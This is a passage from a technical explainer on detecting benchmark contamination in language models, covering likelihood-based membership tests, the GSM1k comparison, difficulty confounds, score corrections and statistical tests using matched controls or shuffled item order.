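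| Model | Score | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Knights and knaves | SAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Perplexity | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| | Self-Critique | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | Perplexity | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| | Self-Critique | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

Self-Critique did better in every column, but the samples are small. With 15 members and 15 non-members, the AUROC of an uninformative score has a standard error of about 0.11, so even 0.72 is only two standard errors above chance. On the 100 SAT puzzles with the Qwen model, the 95% confidence interval was 0.56 to 0.76 for Self-Critique and 0.38 to 0.63 for perplexity. The consistent advantage across models and tasks is more convincing than any single result, but an AUROC of around 0.7 is far too low to justify accusing a developer of training on a particular item.

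Earlier contamination can also interfere with Self-Critique. Tao and colleagues put half of GSM8K's test problems into the reinforcement learning data of a small Qwen model, which had probably trained on some of GSM8K already. Self-Critique's AUROC was 0.59 over the whole test set, but 0.88 on the tenth of the problems that seemed least contaminated by pretraining. AUROC did not improve on random subsets of the same size.

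### Models trained on reasoning traces

Memorization is also harder to detect in reasoning models because the text they train on often isn't the benchmark's own. A developer may take questions from a benchmark, have a stronger model write long solutions, called reasoning traces, and fine-tune on those. The traces are usually private, so an evaluator can score the published question and answer, or the tested model's own output, but not the traces that training made more probable.

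Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, tested ten detection methods in this situation. They trained models on half of the questions in each of six benchmarks and held out the other half as non-members. For each question, they applied each method to eight answers from the tested model and averaged the results.

In one experiment, a Qwen2.5 model was contaminated with test questions while it was first being taught to reason. The average NLL of its answers distinguished those questions from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.755, which fell to 0.613 after reinforcement learning on clean problems. A score that used a reference model did better but also declined, from 0.891 to 0.801. The model had become more confident in its answers to both groups of questions, and the probabilities of those answers had moved closer together.

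The contaminated model's accuracy remained inflated after reinforcement learning, averaging 45.6%, compared with 40.5% for a model trained through the same stages on clean data. Its lead had been 8.8 percentage points before reinforcement learning, so some of its unfair advantage disappeared along with the evidence of contamination. Wang and colleagues report a remaining advantage of 7.1 points, but they compare the contaminated model with a clean one that had no reinforcement learning.

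NLL was even less informative when contamination was the last stage of training. Wang and colleagues took four models that could already reason well and fine-tuned them on benchmark questions with reasoning traces. Average accuracy rose by 3 to 12 percentage points, but the AUROC for NLL was only 0.55 to 0.63. The models gave higher probabilities to their answers after fine-tuning, and the increase was similar for questions they had trained on and questions they had not.

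This resembles the MuSR result. If training on some items improves a model's performance on the whole benchmark, the held-out items no longer show how the model would have behaved without contamination. The NLL of both groups may have fallen, but an evaluator who compares them only in the final model will see almost no difference. Comparing the final model with a copy from before the fine-tuning would reveal the overall change, though that change could also come from legitimate practice on similar problems.

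### Signals outside the text's NLL

Newer methods for detecting contamination in reinforcement learning mostly examine the model's behaviour. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) argues that a model's behaviour on a prompt is a better guide to membership than how well it fits a fixed target. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) uses the tendency of a model's reasoning to converge when a problem comes from its training data. Its tests include RL-MIA and released models such as SimpleRL-32B. For each released model, the members are 300 problems from its reinforcement learning data.

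Other methods look for traces of training in the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes on the way to a prediction. *LaRA* (2026) does this layer by layer, using 30 problems from each model's reinforcement learning data as members and 30 from AIME 2026 as non-members. The two groups can differ in source and date, so part of any separation between them could come from those differences rather than from training, as happened with WikiMIA.

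Dai and colleagues give some reason to doubt that examining a model's internal activity will solve the problem. They measured how much information about the reference solution a simple classifier could extract from each layer. After ordinary fine-tuning, the amount in the deep layers had increased by 0.042 nats more for members than for non-members. After reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the difference was 0.002 nats. At least in this experiment, internal activity contained hardly more evidence of contamination than the model's output did.

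If a weak trace exists, further training can sometimes bring it out. Dai and colleagues also studied a method that uses reinforcement learning to reward a model for reconstructing candidate texts. This training made the reference solutions less predictable overall, but the effect was smaller for those that had been in earlier fine-tuning data. With the stronger version of the method, the difference was about 0.2 nats per token. The method requires access to the model's parameters and enough compute to retrain it, so outsiders can't use it on closed models.

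## Does a low value mean that the model's test score is inflated?

A test score is inflated if the model gets more items right than it would have without contamination. Let yᵢ be 1 if the model answers item i correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let yᵢ* be the result that the same training would have produced without the test items. For a test with n items,

$$\text{inflation}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-y_i^*)$$

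An item raises this sum only if contamination turned a wrong answer into a right one. Suppose a model has memorized the baker problem and assigns it a very low NLL. The item adds nothing to the inflation if the model could have worked out the answer, 42, anyway. It also adds nothing if the web page left out the answer and the model still gets the arithmetic wrong. A model that would have scored 95% on a clean test can gain at most five percentage points, however low the items' NLL is. A model that was trained on the answers alone can have an inflated score even though its NLL on the questions is ordinary.

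Nobody can observe yᵢ* or an item's baseline predictability for a finished model. One way to estimate the average of yᵢ* is to give the model a newly written test that is as hard as the old one.

### New problems in the style of GSM8K

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8K. Annotators working for Scale AI wrote the 1,205 problems of the new test, GSM1k, without help from language models. The researchers kept the problems private, so the models they tested had presumably not trained on them.

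The comparison is valid only if the two tests are equally hard. Each annotator saw three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps to solve, and wrote a new problem that took that many steps. Other annotators then solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem where the solver's answer differed from the intended one. They also discarded problems to make the sizes of the answers match those in GSM8K, because large numbers are harder for models.

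GSM1k seems to have matched GSM8K closely. When people saw four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem, they identified the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 annotators solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, a difference well within the noise.

The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the models. The standard prompt includes five solved problems from GSM8K's training set. The alternative prompt uses examples from elsewhere and a slightly different answer format.

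| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Gap | Gap with alternative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Mixtral 8x22B Instruct | 87.2 | 84.6 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 | −0.6 |

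Yi-6B-Chat had the largest drop, 8 points, with a standard error of about two points. Chance is very unlikely to explain a drop that large, but it could explain many of the smaller gaps. The size of the gap also depends on the prompt. Llama 3 8B Instruct lost 6.2 points with one prompt and 2.3 with the other, so a single gap is a rough estimate of inflation.

The strongest models of the time scored about equally well on both tests. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the developers of these models may have filtered the training data more carefully, or that the models can solve such problems whether or not they have seen them. They favour the second explanation because they judged Mistral Large to be the only Mistral model without a gap between its two scores, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. If they are right, a strong model may have memorized parts of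 GSM8K without this raising its score. Even models with large gaps did not depend entirely on memory, since Phi-2 solved half of the new problems.

### Likelihood and the accuracy gap

Zhang and colleagues tested whether memorization explains the gaps by computing the average log-likelihood per character that each model gave to GSM8K's test set. Models with a higher log-likelihood, and therefore a lower NLL, tended to have larger gaps. Each extra percentage point in the gap went with an increase of about 0.012 in log-likelihood per character.

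It is unclear how strong this relationship is. The abstract gives a Spearman r² of 0.36 (0.32 in the first version), but the main text gives 0.36 as the Spearman correlation itself, with a p-value of 0.03. Spearman's correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 to 1. Here it is either 0.60, with a square of 0.36, or 0.36, with a square of 0.13. The p-value fits the weaker correlation better, because the study tested more than 60 models, most of them open. A correlation of 0.36 has a p-value of 0.03 with about 36 models, while a correlation of 0.60 would have that p-value with only 13.

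Zhang and colleagues also used each model's NLL on GSM8K without a baseline. Subtracting the model's NLL on GSM1k would have removed much of the difference in how well the models predict text in general.

Even a strong correlation across models would not show that the items with a low NLL are the ones on which a particular model gained marks. A model trained on thousands of close imitations of GSM8K would probably have a lower NLL on the real test and a larger accuracy gap than a model trained without them, even if neither trained on any test items. If a model did memorize test items, a gap of 8 percentage points would amount to about 106 of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, but the 106 problems with the lowest NLL might be ones the model would have solved anyway.

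Several models did not fit the pattern. Mixtral 8x22B had the lowest log-likelihood and its instruction-tuned version had the highest, yet their gaps were similar, at 2.0 and 2.6 points. It is odd for such a large model to predict simple word problems worse than every smaller one, so the measurement may be wrong. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps but a relatively low log-likelihood. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reward model used in its training passed on information about correct solutions. This would fit the finding that reinforcement learning can raise accuracy on particular problems without lowering the NLL of their reference solutions. The Llemma models had a high log-likelihood and almost no gap. Their public training data contains a few GSM8K problems, which evidently did not help much.

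Zhang and colleagues conclude that contamination is probably not the whole explanation for the gaps. Developers may collect training data that resembles a benchmark, or choose which version of a model to release by its benchmark score. Choosing by score can inflate the score without any training on test items. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 70%. On a test the size of GSM8K, the standard error of each score is about 1.3 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 2.4 points too high on average. Versions of the same model make many of the same mistakes, so the real effect would be smaller, but it could not be detected from the NLL.

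### Difficulty as a common cause

A model can have a low NLL on the same items it answers correctly simply because those items are easy. Suppose a model has trained on none of a test's 1,000 items. A conventional problem about loaves and prices would still have familiar wording, which lowers its NLL, and a familiar solution, which makes it easier to answer.

| Items | Number | Number with a low NLL | Accuracy |
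|---|---|---|---|
| Easy and conventional | 500 | 300 | 90% |
| Hard and unusual | 500 | 100 | 40% |

The model answers 90% of easy items and 40% of hard items correctly, whether or not their NLL is low. But it gets 77.5% of low-NLL items right and only 56.7% of the others, because a larger share of the low-NLL items are easy. An evaluator who took low NLL as a sign of contamination would wrongly conclude that contamination had raised the model's score.

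On some benchmarks, the scoring method itself links a low NLL to a higher score. Singh and colleagues point out that evaluators often score HellaSwag and PIQA by comparing the likelihoods of the possible answers and taking the most likely one as the model's choice. Anything that lowers the NLL of the correct option, including common phrases that have nothing to do with the test, then makes the model more likely to get the item right.

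Differences in difficulty also distort comparisons between old items and new versions of them. Mehrbakhsh, Garigliotti and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Confounders in Instance Variation for the Analysis of Data Contamination*, using 1,000 addition problems, each worded in seven ways. Before any fine-tuning, the chat version of Llama 2 7B did best with "Find the sum of" and worst with "Perform an addition operation on the numerical values", although the sums were the same.

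They then fine-tuned the model on 700 of the sums, each in one wording, and kept the other 300 as non-members. For several lengths of number, the model did better on unseen sums in an easy wording than on seen sums in a hard one. Comparing only those two groups would have hidden the contamination, while comparing seen sums in the easy wording with unseen sums in the hard one would have exaggerated its effect. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues measured accuracy, not NLL, so their experiment doesn't show how closely NLL follows difficulty, but it does show why the difficulty checks on GSM1k matter. If GSM1k is slightly easier than GSM8K, as the negative gaps of some Claude models may suggest, the true inflation is slightly larger than the gaps.

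### Judging a measure by the gain it predicts

Singh and colleagues judge measures of contamination by the estimated performance gain (the score on the whole test minus the score on the clean-looking items). A good measure, they argue, should flag items that actually helped the model. They choose each measure's cut-off separately for every model and benchmark, so as to maximize

$$z=\frac{\text{estimated performance gain}}{\sigma/\sqrt{N}}$$

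where σ is the standard deviation of the results on the whole benchmark and N is the number of items that look clean. Dividing by the standard error discourages cut-offs that leave only a few clean items and an unreliable estimate.

They applied this to four measures of word-for-word overlap with the training data, using 13 benchmarks and seven Llama and Pythia models. Overlap was often only weakly related to accuracy. On COPA and SIQA, two tests of everyday reasoning, the measures flagged up to about half of the items, but no model showed a significant gain in accuracy. For the largest Llama model, however, the estimated gain was 18 points on HumanEval and 25 on Big Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

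Larger models often gained more from contamination, but on TriviaQA, HellaSwag, COPA and PIQA the larger Llama models gained less. Singh and colleagues suggest that these models already did so well on the clean items that they had little left to gain. The definition of inflation implies this limit, which applies to today's models on most older benchmarks.

However, the method can show a gain when there is none. In the invented example with no contamination, the model scores 65% on the whole test and 56.7% on the items that look clean. The estimated gain is therefore 8.3 points, with a z of 4.3, which looks highly significant. Singh and colleagues warn that a search through unsuitable measures could favour ones that merely flag easy items. This risk is greater for NLL than for overlap, because NLL depends directly on how well the model handles the item.

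### Low loss without a higher score

The most direct way to separate the two effects is to train models with known amounts of contamination and measure both loss and accuracy. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues did this in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (2026) using MATH, a test that requires the model to write out solutions instead of choosing from a list. They trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on web text, adding between 0 and 3,162 copies of the whole test set.

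A single copy lowered the loss on the reference solutions a great deal. To estimate the lowest loss that clean training could reach, the researchers fitted the formula

$$\text{loss}(C)=E+C_0\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where C is the amount of training compute and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. Without contamination, E was 3.59 nats per token. Nearly all the models that had trained on even one copy were already below this value. But with up to 10 copies, accuracy stayed close to that of clean models. It rose sharply only at around 100 copies.

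The loss therefore strongly indicated contamination long before the scores were inflated. The researchers added all 5,000 problems at once, so part of the drop in loss probably came from learning the notation and style of MATH, which are rare in ordinary web text, rather than from memorizing particular problems. Holding out half of the problems would have shown how much this contributed. The estimate of E is also extrapolated from small models, so it only weakly supports the paper's suggestion that one copy is worth more than unlimited clean training.

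The gains in accuracy came from recitation. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the contaminated models solved almost none of them. These models were too small to do competition mathematics, so they could answer correctly only by reciting. Larger models may behave differently, because a capable model might learn a method from a memorized solution.

A recited solution also has to survive the way the model generates text. If the model samples from its unmodified predictions, the probability of reproducing a whole solution is the exponential of minus its summed NLL. With an average of 0.01 nats per token, that is 37% for 100 tokens but only 1.8% for 400. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the NLL of the token at position t usually followed

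$$\text{NLL}_t\approx E+A\,t^{-\alpha}$$

so later tokens were easier to predict once the earlier ones were in place. Here E is the NLL per token that remains far into the solution. If it is clearly above zero, the chance of a perfect recitation shrinks exponentially with length. If E is close to zero and α is above 1, the chance levels off, and the model can recite even very long solutions. For example, with E = 0, A = 0.5 and α = 1.5, it never falls below about 27%.

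Sampling settings affect how much the same memorized text raises a model's test score. Temperature controls how random the model's choices are, and at zero the model always picks the most probable token. Raising it from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40. The NLL of the solutions was the same at both temperatures because it was computed, as usual, from the model's unmodified predictions.

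### Stable accuracy with rising perplexity

Accuracy can also hold steady while NLL gets much worse. Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems with worked solutions and tested it on GSM8K. Accuracy was 75.6% after three passes through the training data and 76.4% after ten. Between those points, the perplexity of GSM8K's reference solutions, given the questions, rose by a factor of about 4.5, which is an increase in NLL of roughly 1.5 nats per token.

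This happened because a problem usually has many correct solutions. The longer the model trained, the more probability it gave to the wording and steps of its own training data, and the less it gave to other ways of writing a correct solution, including the reference. The final answers were still right. The same thing happened on HumanEval, where perplexity rose from 1.66 before fine-tuning to 4.08 after ten passes while accuracy rose from 37.8% to 50.6%.

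An evaluator who compared the two GSM8K models by the NLL of the reference solutions would be less suspicious of the one with the higher test score. Neither score was inflated by training on the test problems, but the longer training did some harm that did not show in the GSM8K score. On six other mathematics tests, average accuracy was 60.2% after three passes and 58.1% after ten. When Ruan and colleagues added a harmless sentence such as "First, let's tackle this step by step together" to the GSM8K prompts, the model with longer training did worse by 1.7 points on average.

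### Correcting the score

If a low NLL is only uncertain evidence of contamination, an evaluator can convert it into a probability instead of sorting items into clean and contaminated. In their work on correcting test scores, Wei and colleagues propose that developers deliberately "spike" the training data with a few randomly chosen test items. Since the developers know which items they inserted, they can fit a curve that turns a likelihood score sᵢ into the probability that item i was in the training data:

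$$p_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a s_i+b)}}$$

This is called Platt scaling. It has only two parameters, a and b, and ten labelled items were enough to fit them.

The first correction gives each item a weight of 1 − pᵢ, so that suspicious items count for less:

$$\text{weighted score}=\frac{\sum_i(1-p_i)\,y_i}{\sum_i(1-p_i)}$$

Another option is to estimate how the model would have done on each item without contamination. Wei and colleagues use a second language model for this. They take its confidence in the correct answer as a sign of how easy the item is, then fit another curve to turn that confidence into cᵢ, the probability that the tested model would have been right. Averaging cᵢ over all items gives the imputed score. The combined score uses cᵢ only to the extent that the item looks contaminated:

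$$\text{combined score}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\big(p_i c_i+(1-p_i)\,y_i\big)$$

In an invented test with four items, the methods give quite different results.

| Item | Result y | Probability of contamination p | Estimated chance of being right without it, c |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| B | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| C | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| D | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The uncorrected score is 75%. Weighting reduces it to 62.5%, mainly because it gives item A very little weight. The imputed score is 52.5%, and the combined score is about 55%.

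Wei and colleagues tested these corrections on the *Hubble* models, which have twins trained without the inserted items. The twins provide the true yᵢ*. They repeatedly drew tests of 500 items, 30% of them contaminated, and compared each corrected score with the clean twin's accuracy. The table gives the root-mean-square error on MMLU in percentage points. In the last two columns, the contaminated items had 64 or 256 copies and were either all easy or all hard for the clean twin.

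| Method | 1 copy | 16 copies | 64 or 256 copies | Easy items contaminated | Hard items contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.8 | 6.4 | 13.1 | 0.5 | 29.2 |
| Weighting | 1.7 | 4.5 | 6.4 | 7.5 | 22.3 |
| Imputation | 3.5 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 15.5 | 10.5 |
| Combined | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 11.2 | 15.4 |

When random items were heavily contaminated, weighting reduced the error from 13.1 points to 6.4, and the combined method reduced it to 1.8. Weighting left about half of the error even though the likelihood scores separated the contaminated items from the clean ones almost perfectly. This is probably because the researchers fitted the curve to items with anywhere from 0 to 256 copies. Items with one copy look much like clean ones, which makes the curve less steep, so heavily copied items keep some of their weight.

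A single copy is very hard to detect, but it caused an error of only 1.8 points before correction. The combined method slightly increased this error. If the contamination consists of exact copies from pretraining, then, the cases that NLL misses may often be those that matter least for interpreting a score.

Removing suspicious items biases the score when contamination is correlated with difficulty. Suppose a test has 50 easy items, of which a clean model gets 90% right, and 50 hard ones, of which it gets 30% right. Its true score is 60%. If the model trains on 30 of the hard items and gets them all right, its score rises to 81%. Removing exactly those 30 items leaves a score of 73%, because most of the remaining 70 are easy. If the model trains on 30 easy items instead, it scores 63%, and removing them lowers the score to 47%. In both cases, the corrected score is wrong by 13 points even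 though the evaluator identified the contaminated items perfectly.

The last two columns of the MMLU results show the same problem. When the contaminated items were hard, weighting still left an error of 22.3 points. When they were easy, the uncorrected score was almost exactly right, and every correction made it less accurate. Developers rarely know which case applies to them. Hard items may be more contaminated if people discuss them more online, or easy items may be more contaminated if they are copies of common textbook exercises.

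Selecting items by low NLL adds a further bias, because it tends to pick out easy items even when contamination is random. Wei and colleagues also tried Singh and colleagues' cut-off rule, which needs no spiked items, with Min-K%++ as the score. In most cases it flagged about 60% of the items, twice the true share. With single copies of random items, the rule produced an error of 10.0 points on HellaSwag and 9.5 on PIQA, compared with 0.9 on both without correction.

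The calibrated methods are more dependable, but the combined method is not always best. On PopQA with heavy random contamination, the combined method reduced the error only from 24.0 to 9.1 points, while imputation alone reduced it to 1.4. But imputation needs several hundred clean items to work well, and a second model that estimates difficulty accurately. The simulation was also easier than practice because the researchers used the twin's answers for the clean items, which removed the differences that two training runs would show even without contamination.

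Outsiders can't spike a model that is already trained, but a developer might not have to spike every benchmark separately. Weighting with plain Min-K% as the score left an error of 5.5 points on heavily contaminated MMLU tests when the curve was fitted to inserted Wikipedia passages, compared with 4.7 points when it was fitted to MMLU itself.

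## What comparison would justify a claim of memorization?

To justify a claim that a model has memorized a test item, we need to estimate how predictable the item would be without memorization. One way is to use matched controls, which are texts of the same kind that the model has not seen. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues turn the comparison between an item and its controls into a statistical test with a known false-positive rate.

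### Ranking an item among unseen texts

The evaluator starts by fixing the procedure: the model, the tokens to score, the context to supply and the false-positive rate to accept. Changing any of these after seeing the scores would undermine the result. The next step is to collect N controls from the same source as the item, with the same format and a similar length. A text with a near-copy in the training data doesn't qualify as a control, even if the exact text was never there. The evaluator then scores the item and the controls in exactly the same way and counts the controls that look at least as memorized as the item. If the score is average NLL per token, the result is

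$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of controls with an NLL no higher than the item's}}{N+1}$$

Statisticians call this a conformal p-value. Cooper and colleagues instead use the probability of a continuation as the score, which gives the same ranking for continuations of equal length.

Suppose the baker problem has an average NLL of 1.1 nats per token, and two of the evaluator's 99 unseen word problems have an average of 1.1 or below. Then p is 3/100, or 0.03. If the model had never trained on the baker problem, the problem would be one more unseen text, equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it would have one of the three lowest NLLs 3% of the time.

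That is fair evidence about one item chosen in advance, but much weaker evidence if the evaluator tests a whole benchmark. Over 500 unseen items, the same cut-off would flag about 15 on average. The actual number could be quite different because every item is compared with the same 99 controls, and if those happen to be hard to predict, too many items will be flagged. Cooper and colleagues give the distribution of the true false-positive rate over random sets of controls. Here, the rate would be between about 0.6% and 7% for 95% of such sets, or between 3 and 36 false flags.

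More controls allow smaller p-values. With N controls, p can't fall below 1/(N+1), so the 60 AIME problems that Anand used as unseen text can't give a p-value below 1.6% for a single model. To keep the chance of any false flag among 500 items at 5%, the simplest correction (Bonferroni's) requires a p-value of at most 0.05/500, or 0.0001, for each item. That takes at least 9,999 controls.

A less demanding option is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false flags among all flags. The evaluator sorts the p-values of the J items from smallest to largest, finds the largest r for which

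$$p_{(r)}\le\frac{r\,\delta}{J}$$

and flags the first r items, where δ is the acceptable share. With 500 items and a δ of 10%, 99 controls can support a claim only if it covers at least 50 items. With 999 controls, the minimum is five. Cooper and colleagues note that the procedure remains valid with shared controls if scores don't tie and the unseen items are independent. Average NLLs rarely tie, but benchmark items that an author wrote from one template are not independent.

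### What the controls have to be like

The stated false-positive rate is guaranteed only if the item and the controls are exchangeable, meaning that an unseen item would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking. A difference in date, topic or formatting breaks this assumption. Blind classifiers used such differences to beat published membership tests without querying a model. If the controls are harder to predict than the item would be had the model not seen it, the real false-positive rate is higher than the stated one.

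Controls that the model did train on lead the evaluator to claim less memorization than the evidence supports, because they raise the threshold an item has to pass. In a test on Wikipedia, Cooper and colleagues found that 12 of their 5,000 controls contained text from before the model's training cut-off. Removing those 12 raised the estimated share of memorized passages from 0.44% to 3.06% at the strictest possible threshold.

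An item that fails the test may still be memorized, because the test controls only false positives and the model may have stored the item in a way that can't be detected with this score and context. If an item passes, it was probably in the training data, but possibly as a near-copy rather than verbatim.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove* that comparing a text with unseen texts can't prove that a model trained on it. The relevant false-positive rate is how often a test would wrongly flag that text across the many models that training without it could have produced. The comparison instead measures how often the test wrongly flags unseen texts for a single model. Suppose, as an extreme example, that models trained without the text have a low loss on it half of the time, by chance, but always have a high loss on the unseen texts. The comparison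 would then suggest a false-positive rate of zero when the real rate is 50%.

Ranking the tested text against controls accounts for the possibility that it is simply easy to predict, if it was drawn at random from the same population as the controls. An unusually predictable text is then no more likely to be the tested one than any given control. This no longer holds when an evaluator picks a text because it looks suspicious, or when an author wants to prove that a model memorized one specific book.

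Zhang and colleagues also point out that publishing a text changes the rest of the web. They imagine that J. K. Rowling drew the name Harry Potter at random from a list that also contained Leo Osborne. A model trained on none of her books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability than "Leo Osborne" in the text, because it would have trained on reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan sites. Unpublished drafts are therefore imperfect controls for a published work.

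Publishing a benchmark has a similar effect on a smaller scale. Suppose its authors wrote 2,000 problems and kept a random 1,000 private. The private half would be an excellent control for style and difficulty, but people would discuss and imitate only the public half. This matters less for benchmarks than in copyright cases, since a forum post that repeats a problem is itself contamination. Imitations that share none of a problem's wording are harder to classify.

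### How low the value has to be

The right cut-off depends heavily on the kind of text. In the Wikipedia test, Cooper and colleagues used 5,000 passages from entries dated 2021 to 2023, all in the training data of OLMo 2 32B, and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and let it continue with the most probable token at each step.

| Length of continuation | Members reproduced exactly | Certified false-positive level |
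|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

For 10 tokens, the false-positive rate is about a quarter of the rate for members, so an experiment on members alone would have overstated memorization considerably. The 0.04% false-positive rate for 50 tokens came from one control that contained older text.

Comparing the probabilities of continuations is much more precise than comparing whether the model reproduced them. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a 10-token continuation counted as memorized only if its probability was above 0.95, while a 50-token continuation needed a probability of only about nine in a million. These cut-offs correspond to average NLLs of about 0.005 and 0.23 nats per token, so no single cut-off would work for both lengths. The longer continuations also gave more evidence of memorization. After subtracting the false-positive rate, Cooper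 and colleagues estimated that 2.64% of the 50-token continuations were memorized, compared with 1.06% of the 10-token ones.

The cut-offs for books were far lower. For each of four books in the training data of Llama 3.1, Cooper and colleagues set the cut-off at the highest probability of any 50-token passage in a newer book by the same author, excluding quotations. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the four cut-offs ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ can therefore be evidence of memorization even though nobody will ever see the model produce it.

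These numbers look much less unusual when expressed as NLL. They correspond to averages of about 0.97 to 1.24 nats per token, or perplexities of 2.6 to 3.5. A perplexity of 2.5 is remarkably low for a page of a novel but may be ordinary for program code.

By this standard, the model had memorized more of *The Da Vinci Code* than of any other book, at 68.5%. The share was 53.3% for *The Hunger Games* and 31.3% for *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Only one passage of the fourth book, *Killer Instinct*, cleared its cut-off, although that book was in the training data too. The exact cut-offs mattered little for the other three books. When Cooper and colleagues made them 100,000 times higher, 55.6% of *The Da Vinci Code* still counted as memorized.

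However, the book results have no certified false-positive rate. The passages overlap and all come from one text, so they aren't independent draws from a population. Each cut-off is the highest value in one comparable book, and a different book might have given a higher one.

### When no good control exists

Comparable unseen items are hard to get for an old public benchmark. Its authors can't write more items under the original conditions, and any others they published at the time may have been in the training data too. Newly written items can come close to the originals, as GSM1k did for GSM8K, but matching their difficulty takes a lot of work.

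Rewriting each item is cheaper, but the rewriting may itself make the items harder or easier. *CleanScore* (2026) proposes a check for this. Every public item i has its original form and K fresh forms that require the same reasoning. With Y equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the gap for an item is

$$D_i=Y_{i,\text{original}}-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}Y_{i,\text{fresh }k}$$

*CleanScore* compares a model's accuracy on public test items with its accuracy on freshly rewritten versions of them. A positive gap means that the model did better on the public wording. The design also includes private control items, which the model can't have trained on. Suppose accuracy is 8 percentage points higher on the public originals than on their rewritten versions, but also 6 points higher on the private originals than on theirs. Most of the public gap is then due to the rewriting. The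 rule for claiming contamination requires two separate intervals to exclude zero, so a mismatch that also appears in the private controls can't produce a claim by itself. An evaluator could make the same comparison with NLL instead of accuracy.

If close controls are impossible, an evaluator can use looser ones and make a more modest claim. Cooper and colleagues give the example of the Sherlock Holmes stories, which are almost certainly in every large training set. Their author is dead, so he can't write new stories to serve as controls. The available controls are unseen mysteries by other writers, or unseen English prose in general. A cautious evaluator would use the strictest cut-off obtained from any of these controls and describe them so that readers can judge how well they match.

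Comparing two training runs does not fully solve the problem either. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) describes continuing to train one model with and without added benchmark items, keeping everything else the same. This measures the effect of the added exposure, but the starting model may already have seen the benchmark. Showing that a model had no exposure at all would require items that are newer than its training data or provably absent from it, with near-copies removed.

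Benchmark authors can spare later evaluators much of this trouble by adding some randomness before publication. Zhang and colleagues recommend publishing a random string along with the data and later ranking its loss among all the strings the authors could have drawn, as in the exposure test. If there were |X| equally likely strings, and the evaluator makes a claim only when the published one ranks in the top k, then

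$$\text{false-positive rate}\le\frac{k}{|X|}$$

If the string is drawn at random from 1,000 possible strings, and the test is positive when the model ranks it among the 10 most likely, the false-positive rate is at most 1%, whatever the model and its training data. The string should be meaningless, so that nobody has a reason to quote it elsewhere. A positive result shows that the model trained on the string, and so probably on the file that contained it, but not which of the file's items the model memorized.

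### The order of the items

In some benchmarks, the order of the items is already a suitable source of randomness. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister et al., 2023) introduced the test mentioned earlier, which compares the published order with shuffled ones. The test assumes that the benchmark's creators shuffled the items before publication, so that only a model trained on the file could have learned which item follows which.

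The simplest version joins all the items into one long text, computes its log-likelihood in the published order and in m random orders, and ranks the results. Like the conformal test, it can't produce a p-value below 1/(m+1), so very strong evidence would require a huge number of shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore split the benchmark into consecutive blocks, called shards, and shuffle the items only within each shard. The statistic for shard i is

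$$s_i=\log p(\text{published order})-\text{average of }\log p(\text{shuffled orders})$$

A t-test then checks whether the average of these differences is above zero. For example, 1,000 items make 50 shards of 20. If the published order is better by 0.5 nats per shard on average, with a standard deviation of 2 nats, the t-statistic is about 1.8 and p is about 0.04. If the average difference is 2 nats instead, t is about 7 and p is far below one in a million.

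Easy wording, common phrases and familiar formats don't affect this comparison, because every order contains the same items. It therefore needs no controls or reference model, but for the same reason it can't identify a memorized item. An advantage of 2 nats per shard is only 0.1 nats per item, and it reflects how well one item predicts the next. A significant result shows that the model trained on the dataset in its published order, not that it memorized the baker problem in particular.

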